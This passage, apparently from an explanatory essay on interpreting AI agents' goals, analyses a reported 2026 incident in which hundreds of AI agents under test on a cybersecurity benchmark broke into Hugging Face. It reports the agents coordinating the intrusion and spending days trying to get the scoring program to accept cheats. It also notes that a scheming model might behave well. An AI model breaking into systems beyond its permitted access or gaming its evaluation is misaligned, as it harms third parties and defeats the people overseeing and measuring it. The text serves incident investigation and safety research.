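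Interpretationists hold that a desire is whatever best explains behaviour, so they should conclude little from a striking transcript until someone has compared the proposed desire with other explanations. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, since a capable schemer might behave well too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends examining a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

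### What did the agents at Hugging Face want?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the benchmark. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They inferred from the agents' actions, written reasoning and messages to one another that the main motive was to understand how the benchmark's scoring program worked.

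Either motive could explain the break-in, but they call for different precautions. Moving the solutions somewhere safer would remove the temptation for an agent that wanted to copy them, but not for one that wanted to find out what the scoring program would accept. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents spent days trying to get the program to accept cheats, which fits the second motive better.

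About 1,200 agents shared a message board, and some 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The attack was sustained and organized, so long tasks don't always make agents incoherent in the ordinary sense. But the agents read one another's messages, so their actions are not 700 independent pieces of evidence for a motive. noze also reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed, so the investigators could not assume every transcript was accurate.

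Summerfield and colleagues' warning about anecdotes applies here too, since this was one incident and the investigators inferred the motive afterwards. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including which "motives" were behind them and how training produced those motives. Researchers could test the investigators' explanation by repeating the benchmark in a sealed simulation, telling some agents how the scoring program works and giving others the solutions. If the investigators are right about the motive, the agents told about the scoring program should try to break in less often than those given the solutions.
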